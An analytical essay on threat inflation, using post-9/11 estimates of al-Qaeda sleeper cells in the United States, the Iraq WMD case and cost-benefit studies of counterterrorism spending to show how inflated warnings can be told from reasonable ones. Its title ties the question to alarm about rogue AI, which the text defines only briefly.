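# Threat inflation and overreaction to non-state groups, and what they imply for alarm about rogue AI

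## What is threat inflation, and how can it be told from a reasonable warning?

Critics often say governments notice dangerous armed groups too late. Al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States on 11 September 2001, in an attack no intelligence agency had foreseen. In June 2014 Islamic State fighters took Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, from a much larger garrison. On 7 October 2023 Hamas broke out of Gaza and surprised the Israeli army. All three are non-state groups, meaning organised armed or clandestine groups that are not part of a government.

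The opposite charge is that governments see such groups as bigger, closer or more capable than they are. According to Just Security, a website on national security law and policy, officials in Washington generally assumed in the first years after 2001 that the next attack could match September 11 and kill thousands of people on American soil. They also believed that thousands of al-Qaeda operatives were already in the country. No attack on that scale followed. Political scientists call this kind of exaggeration threat inflation. *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear* (Thrall and Cramer, 2009) recounts that the term came into popular use with the Bush administration's war on terrorism and its case for invading Iraq.

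Which charge is more accurate also matters for newer alarms, including the alarm about rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside the control of anyone entitled to direct it. But counting the cases on either side requires some way to recognise an inflated warning other than noticing, years later, that nothing happened.

### Three definitions

Thrall and Cramer define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create concern that "goes beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". An attempt counts even if it persuades nobody or the speaker is sincere. Fear that spreads without elites encouraging it does not count, nor does a mistaken estimate that stays classified. The definition is hard to apply because someone has to decide whose analysis is disinterested, and most of what anyone knows about a clandestine group comes from the agencies that fight it. Thrall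 and Cramer offer the definition as a baseline and note that many scholars, including some of their own contributors, find it imperfect.

Benjamin Friedman, in a chapter published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defines threat inflation more briefly as speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger. It need not involve a lie. In his example, a skier on a beginners' slope in New Hampshire hears a warning about avalanches, illustrated with true stories of people buried in the Canadian Rockies, but the speaker leaves out how unlikely an avalanche is in New Hampshire. Friedman thinks politicians do the same when they describe a worst case and omit its probability. His definition covers any speaker, including an agency defending its existing budget, but not beliefs people keep private. He concedes that prudent warning and inflation can be difficult to separate, especially when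 the speaker's job is to warn.

*The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Rosenberg (2025), uses "threat inflation" more narrowly, only for knowingly exaggerating a danger in order to persuade. She calls it "threat emphasis" when people believe the danger is massive and appeal to fear in good faith, and she treats honest misjudgement of a danger's size as a separate matter. If an official believes, on thin evidence, that a militia is about to seize the capital, and says so on television every night, he is inflating the threat by Benjamin Friedman's definition. Under Rosenberg's, he has misjudged the threat and is emphasising it.

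Her distinction matters for blame, but she acknowledges that it is hard to apply because an observer needs to know the speaker's intentions. Dean Acheson, who helped to sell the 1947 programme of aid to Greece and Turkey against communism, later admitted that the job sometimes required rhetoric "clearer than truth", but historians cannot count on such admissions. For judging a long record of warnings, it is more workable to define threat inflation as presenting a danger as larger or more urgent than the evidence available at the time justifies, whether or not the speaker believes it.

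### Four outcomes of a warning

A warning can be right or wrong, and so can the absence of one.

| | The danger materialises | The danger does not materialise |
|---|---|---|
| **Adequate warning** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No adequate warning** | Miss | Correct silence |

By far the most common outcome is that no one warns of a threat and none exists. Parliaments don't hold inquiries into these cases, and public argument is mostly about misses and false alarms. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, use the 11 September attacks as the standard American example of a miss, and the weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have as the standard example of a false alarm. Critics blamed the first on a failure to connect the dots and the second on connecting too many.

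Tetlock and Mellers explain the trade-off between false alarms and misses with signal detection theory, a way of analysing decisions made on noisy evidence. Because the evidence for dangerous and harmless cases overlaps, an analyst cannot avoid mistakes, but she can choose which kind to risk by setting the level of evidence at which she raises the alarm. Tetlock and Mellers imagine two equally skilled forecasters, one who accepts many false alarms to avoid a single miss and one who does the opposite. Only better evidence or better analysis gives more hits with fewer false alarms. Blame moves the threshold back and forth. After a miss, the agencies warn more readily until they get a reputation for crying wolf, and then they grow cautious, which makes another miss more likely.

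The number of false alarms a sound agency produces depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all comparable cases in which the outcome occurs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 armed groups in every 1,000 will become seriously dangerous, and that an agency warns about 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. It will give 9 correct warnings and 99 false alarms. Eleven of every twelve warnings will be false, even though the agency judges 90 per cent of the groups correctly. A long list of failed warnings is therefore weak evidence of inflation unless the speakers claimed that each danger was likely.

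The table also doesn't show that a warning can look like a false alarm to outsiders when it leads the police to break up a plot, because no attack follows.

### Estimate and response

An analyst estimates how likely and severe a danger is, a politician presents the estimate to the public, and a government responds. Any one of these steps can go wrong even if the others are done well.

Tetlock and Mellers want analysts to supply probabilities and elected officials to decide how much a missed threat matters compared with a false alarm. If a vice president regards even a 1 per cent chance of missing an Iraqi weapons programme as intolerable (the view that the journalist Ron Suskind attributed to Dick Cheney), he may argue for that in public, but he should not press the analysts to raise their estimate. Even if the estimate is accurate, his policy could still be an overreaction, meaning a response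 that does more harm in total than it can reasonably be expected to prevent.

Los Angeles closed its schools over a terrorist threat in December 2015. The police chief spoke of "an abundance of caution", and the closure inconvenienced millions of people, as Fortune (2015) reported. We can infer little from the decision alone about how likely he thought an attack was. One person might have closed the schools over a one in a hundred chance of an attack, while another might have kept them open under guard at one in ten. To call the closure an overreaction, a critic has to compare the harm it caused with the harm risked by keeping the schools open.

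The Iraq war is the case scholars have studied most closely, though the main target was a state and the alleged link to al-Qaeda was only part of the argument for war. An analysis from Brookings (2016), a Washington research institute, blames both the intelligence agencies and the administration. It finds that the agencies overestimated Iraq's weapons programmes, though by less than many people believe, and that the administration then exaggerated those estimates to argue for immediate war. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, places nearly all the blame on the administration, arguing that it chose among assessments for their political usefulness.

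Both accounts have evidence behind them, but for different claims. Kaufmann points to an October 2002 intelligence estimate that judged Saddam Hussein unlikely to strike the United States unprovoked with such weapons. Officials were telling the public at the time that the country could not run the risk, so the exaggeration came from how they presented the threat. On the nuclear programme, the analysts themselves were wrong. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, recounts in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) that they concluded Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium. The tubes were actually for conventional rockets, as some of the evidence had indicated.

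### What one outcome can prove

Suppose an agency estimates a 10 per cent chance that a militia will attack the capital this year. If the estimate is sound, no attack will follow nine in ten warnings of this kind, so a year without one does not show that the agency inflated the threat. An attack would not show that the agency should have said 90 per cent, either. Tetlock and Mellers point out that a single case can refute only a forecaster who said zero or 100 per cent.

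A single outcome is some evidence of whether a warning was inflated. If one analyst puts the chance of an attack within a year at 10 per cent and another puts it at 90, a year without an attack favours the first estimate by nine to one. If the second estimate were 50 per cent, the same year would favour the first by less than two to one, which is weak evidence. A series of warnings is more informative. If ten independent warnings each have a 10 per cent chance of coming true, all ten will come to nothing about 35 per cent of the time, compared with about once in a thousand if each has a 50 per cent chance.

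All this assumes the speaker gave a number. Many official warnings use words like "could" or "may" instead, and Tetlock and Mellers cite research in which readers took such words to mean widely different probabilities. A warning that an attack "could" come is compatible with any outcome because, like the avalanche story, it gives a possibility without its odds.

With enough numerical judgements, researchers can measure calibration, which is how closely the probabilities people give match how often they turn out to be right. Jeffrey Friedman collected more than 63,000 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they rated 90 per cent likely were true 57 per cent of the time, and statements they rated 10 per cent likely were true 32 per cent of the time. In a further experiment, he gave different officials opposite versions of the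 same question, such as whether Islamic State had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, or the reverse. The probabilities for the two versions should add up to about 100 per cent. Over 280 questions, the sum averaged 110 per cent, so the officials leaned towards believing whichever statement they were shown.

Friedman suggests that this tendency may contribute to threat inflation, since people who ask only whether a group is planning an attack will tend to conclude that it is. But his evidence comes from quick survey answers, mostly about present facts, given without the checking that goes into a real assessment. He also cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit, which were too cautious. His results give a reason to suspect confident warnings in general, but they don't show which ones are inflated.

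### Three tests that do not need the outcome

Kaufmann proposes four signs of inflation that can be spotted while the matter is still open: claims beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible, worst-case assertions on many barely related questions, double standards in weighing intelligence, and circular reasoning. Together with his account of how officials treated claims that had failed, these signs give three tests: whether the claim fit the evidence then available, whether the speaker judged comparable dangers by the same standard, and whether the speaker revised the claim when the evidence failed to appear.

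Some claims about Iraq fit the evidence badly. In September 2002 Cheney said there was a credible report that Mohammed Atta, one of the 11 September hijackers, had met an Iraqi intelligence officer in Prague. The report came from a single informant whom Czech intelligence did not find credible, and the FBI and the CIA had been telling the administration for months that it was unfounded. Officials also reasoned in a circle, citing Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had the weapons and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

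Realist scholars, who start from the premise that no state can read another's intentions, object that this test is seldom usable. As Thrall and Cramer summarise their case, evidence about threats supports many readings, leaders have good reason to attend to the worst one, and it is mostly impossible to know what lay outside the plausible range at the time. The objection is strong for the aluminium tubes, where the centrifuge reading was wrong but reasonable people could hold it. It is much weaker for the Prague meeting, because the government's own agencies had looked into the report and rejected it. When an estimate was merely pessimistic, people will often continue to dispute whether it was inflated.

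The same-standard test requires a second case for comparison. An essay on the blog of PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, gives several. America was "held hostage" when Iranians seized its citizens in 1979 and when kidnappers took others in Lebanon in the 1980s, but not when the same thing happened repeatedly in Colombia or during the Iraq War. Slobodan Milošević in Serbia became a cause for alarm, but Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe did not. Kaufmann makes a similar comparison about terrorism, to which Hussein gave far less practical support than Syria or Iran did. Unequal alarm shows that something other than the size of the danger affects the reaction. It does not show which reaction was wrong, and sometimes the right correction is to worry more about the neglected case. Critics can also dispute whether the two dangers are comparable.

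Revision is the most useful test of warnings about clandestine groups, and the easiest to misapply. The Bush administration did withdraw some claims, but after the invasion of Iraq had begun in March 2003. The president acknowledged that September that there was no evidence of Hussein's involvement in the 11 September attacks, and in January 2004 his secretary of state, Colin Powell, retracted a claimed link between Iraq and al-Qaeda.

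The more thorough a search is, the more finding nothing should lower confidence in a claim. Say an official thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a city contains a sleeper cell, a group of operatives who live inconspicuously until told to act. If the police would find such a cell 80 per cent of the time and they find nothing, his estimate should drop to about 17 per cent. If they would find it only 10 per cent of the time, it should drop to about 47 per cent. So an official who keeps warning after one weak search may be reasoning well. After many thorough searches, he needs some independent reason to believe that the cell exists. If he answers that finding nothing only shows how well the operatives hide, he is allowing no search result to count against his claim.

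## Why did US officials think thousands of al-Qaeda operatives were in the country?

On 11 July 2002, ten months after the September 11 attacks, the Washington Times reported that about 5,000 al-Qaeda members and supporters were in the United States. The newspaper took the figure from classified intelligence reports, according to a summary in The Week's *Hunting al Qaida* (2002). Earlier estimates were in the hundreds.

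Federal law enforcement officials discounted the story the same day. An FBI official told the Los Angeles Times that the bureau was investigating as many as 500 people nationwide and monitoring as many as 200 of them (*Terror Cells Active in U.S.*, 2002). Government sources told CNN that the FBI was closely watching fewer than 100 suspected operatives (CNN report carried by News On 6, 2002).

In testimony to a House committee that Thursday, Attorney General John Ashcroft described a "hidden but active presence" of al-Qaeda in the country and warned of sleeper terrorists whom the government had not yet identified (Ashcroft 2002, *Testimony of Attorney General John Ashcroft*). He did not say how many there were. Of the roughly 1,200 people detained after the attacks, 73 were still in federal custody that day, and none of those 73 faced terrorism-related charges.

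### From thousands to a handful

Officials who believed in hidden cells reasoned largely from the September 11 plot, whose hijackers had lived in the country for months or longer before they struck. In *Sept. 11*, a report for the news agency UPI, Kirkland (2002) wrote that Tom Ridge, the White House director of homeland security, thought it "very foolhardy" to conclude that al-Qaeda had sent only those 19 men. A senior Justice Department official told Kirkland that at least 10,000 people had passed through al-Qaeda's Afghan training camps in the months before the attacks. The FBI also had statements from captured al-Qaeda members. But agents had rounded up more than 1,300 suspects without finding a cell, according to OODA Loop's short news brief *FBI fails to expose al-Qaeda networks*. Ridge could not explain why, but he thought the government should assume that some cells remained.

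On 31 October 2002 UPI published a much more alarming account. About half a dozen serving and retired federal officials, all unnamed, told the agency that secret reports put the number of trained al-Qaeda operatives in the country at between 2,000 and 5,000. FBI officials said that most cities with sizeable Muslim communities had cells. One of them called the cells "up and active" and mentioned intercepted conversations between groups. Larry Johnson, a former senior counter-terrorism official who agreed to be named, thought the number might be around 2,000.

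By February 2003 the FBI's public figure was far lower. In *War on Terrorism* (2003), his written testimony to the Senate intelligence committee, FBI director Robert Mueller said the bureau strongly suspected several hundred extremists in the country of having links to al-Qaeda. They mainly raised funds, recruited and trained, he wrote, although al-Qaeda could mobilise one or more groups of them for an attack. He thought the greatest threat came from cells the FBI had not yet identified. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Al Qaeda Lurking in U.S., FBI Warns* (2003), Mueller did not explain in public how the bureau had reached its figure, and the senators did not press him because they were more interested in Saddam Hussein's weapons.

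Two years later the FBI's own analysts wrote, in a secret 32-page assessment, that they had "not identified any true 'sleeper' agents in the US" and had found no evidence of concealed cells or networks. ABC News' *Secret FBI Report Questions Al Qaeda Capabilities* (2005) made the assessment public that March. The analysts believed that al-Qaeda's leaders wanted to attack the country, but thought the group's ability to do so was unclear because it depended on getting operatives in and keeping them there.

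In July 2007 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released the main judgments of *The Terrorist Threat to the US Homeland*, a National Intelligence Estimate, which is the most authoritative kind of assessment that American intelligence agencies write together. The agencies reported that since September 11 they had discovered "only a handful" of people in the country with ties to al-Qaeda's senior leadership.

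### How the figure was made

The officials who spoke to UPI said that analysts had estimated 2,000 to 5,000 operatives by combining immigration and census data with the number of people trained in Afghanistan. The officials did not disclose the calculation, and an FBI source called the results "only conjectural probabilities". The analysts probably started with a large, counted population and multiplied it by a series of guessed proportions.

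Suppose, with invented numbers, that official records show 1 million men of fighting age from countries where an armed group recruits. An analyst guesses that 5 per cent of them sympathise with the group, that 20 per cent of the sympathisers would fight for it, and that 30 per cent of those have been through one of its camps. She arrives at 3,000 trained operatives without having identified any. The total would be 375 if each share were really half what she guessed, and 24,000 if each were double. She will conclude that some operatives are there unless she sets one of the shares at zero.

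Officials could have checked their total against another of their own estimates. HeraldNet's *Al-Qaida tentacles circle the world, Bush contends* reported that they believed 15,000 to 20,000 people had trained in al-Qaeda's Afghan camps since 1996. For 2,000 to 5,000 of them to be in the United States, between a tenth and a third of everyone who had trained in the camps would have had to move there. But many of those trainees were local insurgents, spread over dozens of countries. UPI's figure included people who had trained elsewhere, which would lower the share, but nobody said by how much.

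### Supporters, suspects and operatives

OODA Loop's *Thousands in US Suspected of Al Qaeda Ties* describes the 5,000 people in the July 2002 estimate as "members and supporters". In October the upper figure was still 5,000, but UPI's sources described trained operatives. They may have had a new estimate, or someone may have relabeled the old one. *Is terrorism's threat overblown?*, an article from more than a year after the attacks, gives the number as up to 5,000 "sleepers", which it defines as persons with connections to al-Qaeda, whether or not they had any training.

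Lisa Myers (2003) distinguished the groups more carefully in *FBI Tracks Al Qaeda in U.S*, a report for NBC News in the week of Mueller's testimony. The table lists her figures beside the others.

| Date | Group counted | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2002 | Members and supporters | about 5,000 | OODA Loop |
| July 2002 | People under FBI investigation | up to 500 | Los Angeles Times |
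| July 2002 | People the FBI was monitoring | up to 200 | Los Angeles Times |
| July 2002 | Suspected operatives under close watch | fewer than 100 | News On 6 |
| October 2002 | Trained operatives | 2,000 to 5,000 | UPI |
| February 2003 | Extremists with suspected links to al-Qaeda | several hundred | Mueller |
| February 2003 | Sympathisers | up to 1,000 | Myers |
| February 2003 | People with strong connections to al-Qaeda | 20 to 40 | Myers |
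| February 2003 | Men believed to have trained in its camps | almost a dozen | Myers |

In the rows where investigators had names for the people counted, the numbers range from about a dozen to 500. Even these figures don't agree well. In the same week that Myers reported almost a dozen camp graduates in the whole country, a counter-terrorism official told the Los Angeles Times that there were about 20 in a single city, among some 200 associates and sympathisers being watched.

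Reporters further blurred the distinction between the groups. The Los Angeles Times began its account of Mueller's testimony by reporting that hundreds of operatives were in hiding and planning potentially catastrophic attacks. CBS News' *Feds See Imminent Terror Threat* (2003), on the same hearing, described several hundred extremists who focused mainly on fund-raising, recruitment and training, which is closer to what Mueller had written.

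### The people the FBI did find

Some of the suspects were real al-Qaeda recruits. In September 2002 the FBI arrested five men from Lackawanna, New York, and a sixth was brought back from Bahrain. Larry Mefford, head of the FBI's counter-terrorism division, told a Senate subcommittee that the men had attended an al-Qaeda camp in Afghanistan in 2001, where they learned to use assault rifles and Osama bin Laden gave a speech (*Testimony of Mr Larry Mefford*, 2003). All six pleaded guilty to providing material support to al-Qaeda. Prosecutors had called the group a sleeper cell, but Mefford mentioned no plan of attack, and Robert Mueller cited the men as an example of the support al-Qaeda could draw on.

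Iyman Faris, a truck driver in Ohio, was closer to an actual operation. Mefford described him as a key operative whom al-Qaeda had asked to help identify targets in the United States. The government announced his guilty plea in June 2003. The FBI was also looking for Adnan El Shukrijumah. Captured al-Qaeda members had said the organisation had sent him to carry out attacks in the country.

Ali al-Marri fits the official warnings best. In 2001 Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, al-Qaeda's head of external operations, told him to enter the United States no later than 10 September and stay for an undetermined time. Al-Marri admitted this in the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement and Stipulation of Facts* (2009). He arrived with his family on 10 September to study at Bradley University in Peoria, Illinois, having collected $10,000 from an al-Qaeda financier on the way. He rarely went to class, and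 he researched how toxic cyanide compounds were, what they cost and where to buy them. For six weeks he tried to telephone his al-Qaeda contacts but never got through. After FBI agents interviewed him on 2 October, he sometimes travelled more than 160 miles to a payphone.

Marri was arrested on 12 December 2001. The Bush administration later declared him an enemy combatant and held him without charge for more than five years (Los Angeles Times, *Marri pleads guilty to helping 9/11 architects*, 2009).

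This case is hard to reconcile with the FBI's 2005 statement that it had identified no true sleeper agents. Mefford had told the Senate in 2003 that an al-Qaeda detainee had named al-Marri as a "sleeper" operative whose job was to support new arrivals. Prosecutors used the same term in 2009, according to JURIST's *Al-Marri pleads guilty to terrorism charges in federal court* (2009).

The word "true" probably explains the discrepancy. In *Testimony of Robert S. Mueller, III* (2005), given on 16 February 2005, the same date as the secret assessment, Mueller distinguished a true sleeper, who has been in place for years, from an operative who has only recently entered the country. Al-Marri had been in Illinois for three months when he was caught, so he probably belonged to the second category. But if a sleeper is anyone who lives inconspicuously in the target country until told to act, al-Marri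 qualified, and the correct count in 2005 was at least one.

So Ridge was right that al-Qaeda had sent more than 19 people, but one student in Peoria does not make thousands likely. Al-Marri's case is also some evidence of how well a trained operative could hide. He used coded emails, aliases, prepaid calling cards and software that concealed his browsing, yet FBI agents were talking to him three weeks after the attacks. This is only one case, though, and an operative who escaped notice altogether would not be in the record.

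### When is finding nothing evidence of absence?

In his February 2005 testimony, Mueller wrote that he remained "very concerned about what we are not seeing". He argued that covert operatives learn to appear harmless, which makes them very difficult to detect. John Brennan, a former director of the National Counterterrorism Center, made a similar point in Frontline's *Assessing the Threat* (2006). When told that no one had identified a sleeper cell, he replied that a sleeper cell is by definition sleeping. He believed that some people in the country were working for al-Qaeda.

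They were right that a weak search proves little, but by 2005 the FBI was searching much harder than it had in 2001. It had just under 2,200 agents working on counter-terrorism before the attacks and about 3,500 a year later. By June 2003 it had investigated more than 4,000 threats. In May 2004, after reports of a planned attack that might coincide with the presidential election, it set up a task force of thousands of staff, who spent seven months reviewing the bureau's counter-terrorism investigations and informants and checking every tangible lead.

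To see how much this should matter, suppose an official starts out 80 per cent sure that a hidden network exists. As her agency hires more investigators, its chance of finding the network in a given year, if there is one, rises, but it finds nothing. All the numbers are invented.

| | Chance of finding a real network that year | Her estimate that it exists after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 80% |
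| Year 1 | 20% | 76% |
| Year 2 | 40% | 66% |
| Year 3 | 60% | 43% |
| Year 4 | 60% | 24% |

She starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the network exists. For each year that investigators find nothing, she multiplies those odds by the chance that they would have missed a real network, which is 0.8 in the first year and 0.4 in the last. A colleague who started with the same odds but gave each year's search only a 5 per cent chance of finding a real network would still be about 77 per cent sure after four years that it exists.

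Amy Zegart, a scholar of the intelligence agencies, told Frontline that she did not know whether there were sleeper cells in the country and did not think the FBI knew either. By her count, the CIA and the FBI had 23 opportunities to penetrate the September 11 plot and missed them all. This is a good reason to doubt the agencies' skill, at least before 2001. But if a plot with 19 hijackers produced 23 opportunities, several thousand operatives would have produced many more, at a time when a large part of the FBI was looking for them.

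The supposed number of operatives matters even more. Suppose the FBI has only a 1 per cent chance of detecting any particular operative in a year, independently of the others. If there are five operatives, it has a 95 per cent chance of finding none of them. If there are 2,000, it should expect to find 20, and the chance of finding none is about one in 500 million. In practice, detections would not be independent, because operatives who learned the same methods might all evade the FBI in the same way, so the chance of finding none of the 2,000 would be higher. Still, years of finding almost nobody are strong evidence against thousands of operatives but very weak evidence against five, so Mueller's concern was reasonable if he had a few people in mind.

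The lack of attacks also counted against the higher figure. National Review (2004) published the argument that terrorist organisations with a couple of thousand potential suicide bombers would have used them. The argument is weaker for sleepers, who may have orders to wait, but it gets stronger with each year without an attack. The political scientist John Mueller, in *Is There Still a Terrorist Threat?* (2006), complained that people who had once predicted imminent attacks were now crediting the new security measures for the lack of them. If al-Qaeda's operatives were as determined and inventive as officials assumed, he wrote, they "should be here by now". The main evidence on whether the security measures deserve the credit is the plots that came to light later.

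### Was the threat inflated?

The claim that thousands of trained operatives were in the country did not fit the evidence available in 2002. Law enforcement officials rejected the figure of 5,000 on the day it appeared, the FBI was investigating a tenth as many people, and one of the bureau's sources described the later range as conjecture. Whoever presented that range to reporters as a number of trained operatives was inflating the threat, even if he believed it. Agencies that wanted money and new powers had reasons to prefer a high figure, but the published accounts don't show that officials gave it for those reasons.

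Not everyone in the government believed there were thousands of operatives. Among the officials who spoke under their own names, only Johnson, who had already left his post, gave a figure that high. Ashcroft made the far more modest claim that some sleepers remained unidentified, and the later discovery of Faris gives it some support. But Ashcroft gave no number, so his warning was compatible with one hidden operative or with 5,000, and he issued it on the day the newspapers were reporting 5,000.

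Mueller's figure of several hundred is harder to judge, because he never explained where it came from, but his 2003 testimony to the senators allows a comparison with other groups. He said that Hamas and the Lebanese group Hezbollah both had a significant presence in the United States and the capability to attack there, but that neither seemed to have enough incentive to give up fund-raising and recruitment for violence. Al-Qaeda's suspected associates were also mostly raising funds and recruiting, yet he treated them as people whom al-Qaeda could mobilise. He had good reason to take al-Qaeda's intentions more seriously, since it had carried out the September 11 attacks and its leaders were calling for more. Some press coverage went further and counted its fund-raisers as attackers, which those facts did not justify.

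The FBI's analysts changed their assessment as the searches came up empty, but they did so in secret, and the public found out three weeks later because someone leaked the document. In public, Mueller told the Senate that the FBI might never know whether anyone had been planning an attack around the 2004 election, but he was certain that the bureau's response had helped to disrupt any plans there might have been. It is hard to think of anything the task force could have found, or failed to find, that would have counted against this claim.

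The 2007 estimate was better argued. The agencies had reported only a handful of discoveries but still judged that the country was in "a heightened threat environment". Frances Townsend, President Bush's homeland security adviser, conceded that there was no credible evidence of an imminent attack, according to RFE/RL's *U.S.: Government Report Says Al-Qaeda Planning New U.S. Attacks* (2007). The agencies may have been too pessimistic, but they pointed to al-Qaeda's safe haven in Pakistan's tribal areas and the survival of its top leaders, both of which other analysts could check, rather than to operatives nobody could find.

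## Was there no second 9/11 because the threat was small or because defences worked?

Al-Qaeda never repeated the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the FBI never found the thousands of operatives that some officials believed were in the United States. Perhaps the group was incapable of a second attack on that scale, or perhaps security measures at home or the military campaign against its bases abroad prevented one. There would have been few attacks either way, so we cannot tell from the low toll alone which explanation is right.

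### Fifty cases

Mueller and Stewart, in *The Terrorism Delusion* (2012), argued that the threat had been small all along. John Mueller (not the FBI director Robert Mueller) is the political scientist who asked why al-Qaeda's operatives had not shown up, and Mark Stewart is an engineer who studies risk. They examined the 50 publicly known cases of Islamist extremist terrorism since September 2001 in which the United States was, or seemed to be, the target.

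In 24 of the 50 cases, the authorities essentially created the plot or did much to advance it, usually through an informant or an undercover officer. In Dallas in 2009, for example, a Jordanian on a student visa worked with three FBI agents and tried to detonate a fake bomb in the basement of a skyscraper. In 16 cases, the suspects came up with the plot themselves, however sketchy, and it failed because the authorities disrupted it. Three more involved connections that officials thought might have grown into a plot, such as the Lackawanna men's visit to an al-Qaeda camp. Only seven cases involved an actual or attempted attack.

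Three of those seven attacks killed people, 16 in all. A gunman killed two people at Los Angeles airport in 2002. In 2009 another gunman killed a soldier at a recruitment centre in Little Rock, Arkansas, and an army psychiatrist killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. Nobody had managed to detonate even a primitive bomb. In the 1970s, by contrast, the United States had 60 to 70 terrorist incidents a year, most of them bombings.

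The 24 stings are the hardest cases to interpret. Nobody can know what the men would have done if the FBI had left them alone, so the stings are weak evidence for either explanation. Mueller and Stewart think most of the men would never have plotted an attack without the informant, though they accept that a few might eventually have done serious damage on a small scale. The judge who sentenced the men behind a plot to bomb synagogues in the Bronx found them ready to do real violence but "utterly inept", and she was certain there would have been no crime if the government had not planned it.

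Mueller and Stewart put an American's chance of dying in a terrorist attack at one in 3.5 million a year, compared with one in 22,000 for homicide and one in 8,000 for a car accident. Their figure includes the deaths of 11 September. If it counted only the 16 later deaths, it would be about one in 200 million a year.

### How many attacks would the spending have to stop?

By Mueller and Stewart's estimate, the United States was spending $75 billion a year more on domestic security and intelligence than before the attacks. They tested whether this was worthwhile with a break-even analysis, a calculation of how many attacks a security measure would have to prevent to repay its cost. The yearly benefit of a measure is

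benefit = (successful attacks expected without it) × (loss per attack) × (share of the risk it removes)

The measure breaks even when the benefit equals the cost, so

attacks needed = cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of the risk removed)

They assumed a loss of $500 million per attack, probably somewhat more than the car bomb left in Times Square in 2010 would have caused. They also assumed that the older security measures and a more watchful public would halve the risk, and that the new spending would remove a further 45 per cent of the original risk. The result is

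$75 billion ÷ ($500 million × 0.45) ≈ 333 attacks a year

Mueller and Stewart described this as about one large attack a day that the new spending would have to stop. But 333 is the number that would succeed each year with no protection at all. The older measures would stop about 167 of them and the new ones 150, leaving about 17 a year that would still succeed. At $500 million each, the 150 attacks stopped by the new measures would have caused $75 billion in losses. No attack of that size succeeded in the decade after 2001. If the assumptions about effectiveness are roughly right, the new spending did not pay for itself by stopping attacks of this kind.

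But the answer depends heavily on the size of the attack. If each attack costs $100 billion, the number needed falls from 333 a year to about 1.7. The table repeats the calculation for four sizes. Two come from Mueller and Stewart's *Terrorism and Bathtubs* (2018), which estimates the full cost of the 2005 London bombings at $5 billion and of the September 11 attacks at about $250 billion.

| Loss per attack | Attacks needed to break even | Attacks the new measures would stop | Attacks that would still succeed |
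|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 333 a year | 150 a year | 17 a year |
| $5 billion | 33 a year | 15 a year | 5 every 3 years |
| $100 billion | 1.7 a year | 3 every 4 years | 1 every 12 years |
| $250 billion | 0.7 a year | 3 every 10 years | 1 every 30 years |

If the attacks being prevented would each cost $100 billion, a decade without a successful one would be unsurprising, so the lack of catastrophes does not refute the claim that the spending paid for itself by preventing them. But if there had been 1.7 attempts a year before 2001, and the measures then in place had stopped half of them, one should have succeeded about every 14 months. Only one attack on that scale ever has. To explain this, defenders of the spending would have to add that al-Qaeda had just become far more dangerous than any earlier group, and would have stayed so.

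### Plots the public never heard about

Dick Cheney claimed in 2009 that the security measures introduced after 9/11 had saved "perhaps hundreds of thousands of lives". Officials often say they have also foiled plots they cannot disclose. If that is true, the 50 public cases are a poor guide to the threat.

Mueller and Stewart doubt there were many such plots. When Dana Priest of the Washington Post asked officials for examples, even in general terms, she received none. Marc Sageman, a terrorism specialist who had followed plots from inside the intelligence community, told Mueller he had not seen any significant plot that the government had disrupted and kept secret. The authorities have jailed or deported perhaps hundreds of would-be terrorists on lesser charges because they lacked the evidence for a terrorism conviction, but Mueller and Stewart consider these people even less likely to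 have done serious harm than those tried for terrorism.

They also ask why so few plots came to light in the first months and years after September 2001, before the new defences were in place. A sensible terrorist would have hurried to act before the police caught up with him. Their list has only eight cases from before 2004, and only two of those involved an attempted attack: the Los Angeles airport shooting and a British man's attempt to ignite explosives in his shoes on an airliner in December 2001. The police may have overlooked some early plots, but a plot that nobody stopped should have ended in an attack unless the plotters gave up.

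This adds to the evidence that there were not thousands of hidden operatives, but it is weaker evidence about a group that had taken years to prepare the September 11 attacks and then lost its Afghan bases within months.

Defences can also discourage people from plotting at all, which leaves no foiled plot to count. In 2018 Mueller and Stewart conceded that security had probably deterred attacks on military bases and aircraft, but they pointed out that anyone determined to kill could choose a shopping centre or a crowd instead. This objection applies more to guards and barriers than to surveillance, because a plotter who suspects that an accomplice is an informant has reason to give up, whatever the target.

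The best evidence that surveillance worked comes from *Jihadist Terrorism in the United States* (2025), by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. It covers 140 attacks and plots between 1994 and 1 January 2025 by people who sympathised with groups such as al-Qaeda or Islamic State. Over the last 20 of those years, 23 attacks or plots involved direct contact with a foreign terrorist organisation, and only four of them (17 per cent) led to an attack. Of the 106 without such contact, 43 (40 per cent) did. CSIS thinks contact with known terrorists makes plotters easier to detect. If so, surveillance worked best against the organised plots that were most likely to produce another September 11. But the numbers are small, and organised plots may also take longer to prepare, which gives any police force more time to find them.

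### The loss of the Afghan camps

The break-even analysis covers only domestic spending. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *2014 Jihadist Terrorism and Other Unconventional Threats* (2014) emphasised al-Qaeda's setbacks abroad, where it had lost its Afghan sanctuary and most of its leadership. In testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee, the journalist Peter Bergen partly credited American drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen for the lack of al-Qaeda attacks in the United States, but conceded that nobody can decisively measure the effect of a programme designed to prevent attacks.

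Some evidence suggests that training matters. *Jihad on Main Street*, a Stanford study of 26 plots and attacks since 2001, judged only seven serious and linked the serious bomb plots to the plotters' contacts with veteran jihadists. A campaign that kills trainers and closes camps could therefore leave a group with followers who want to attack but do not know how.

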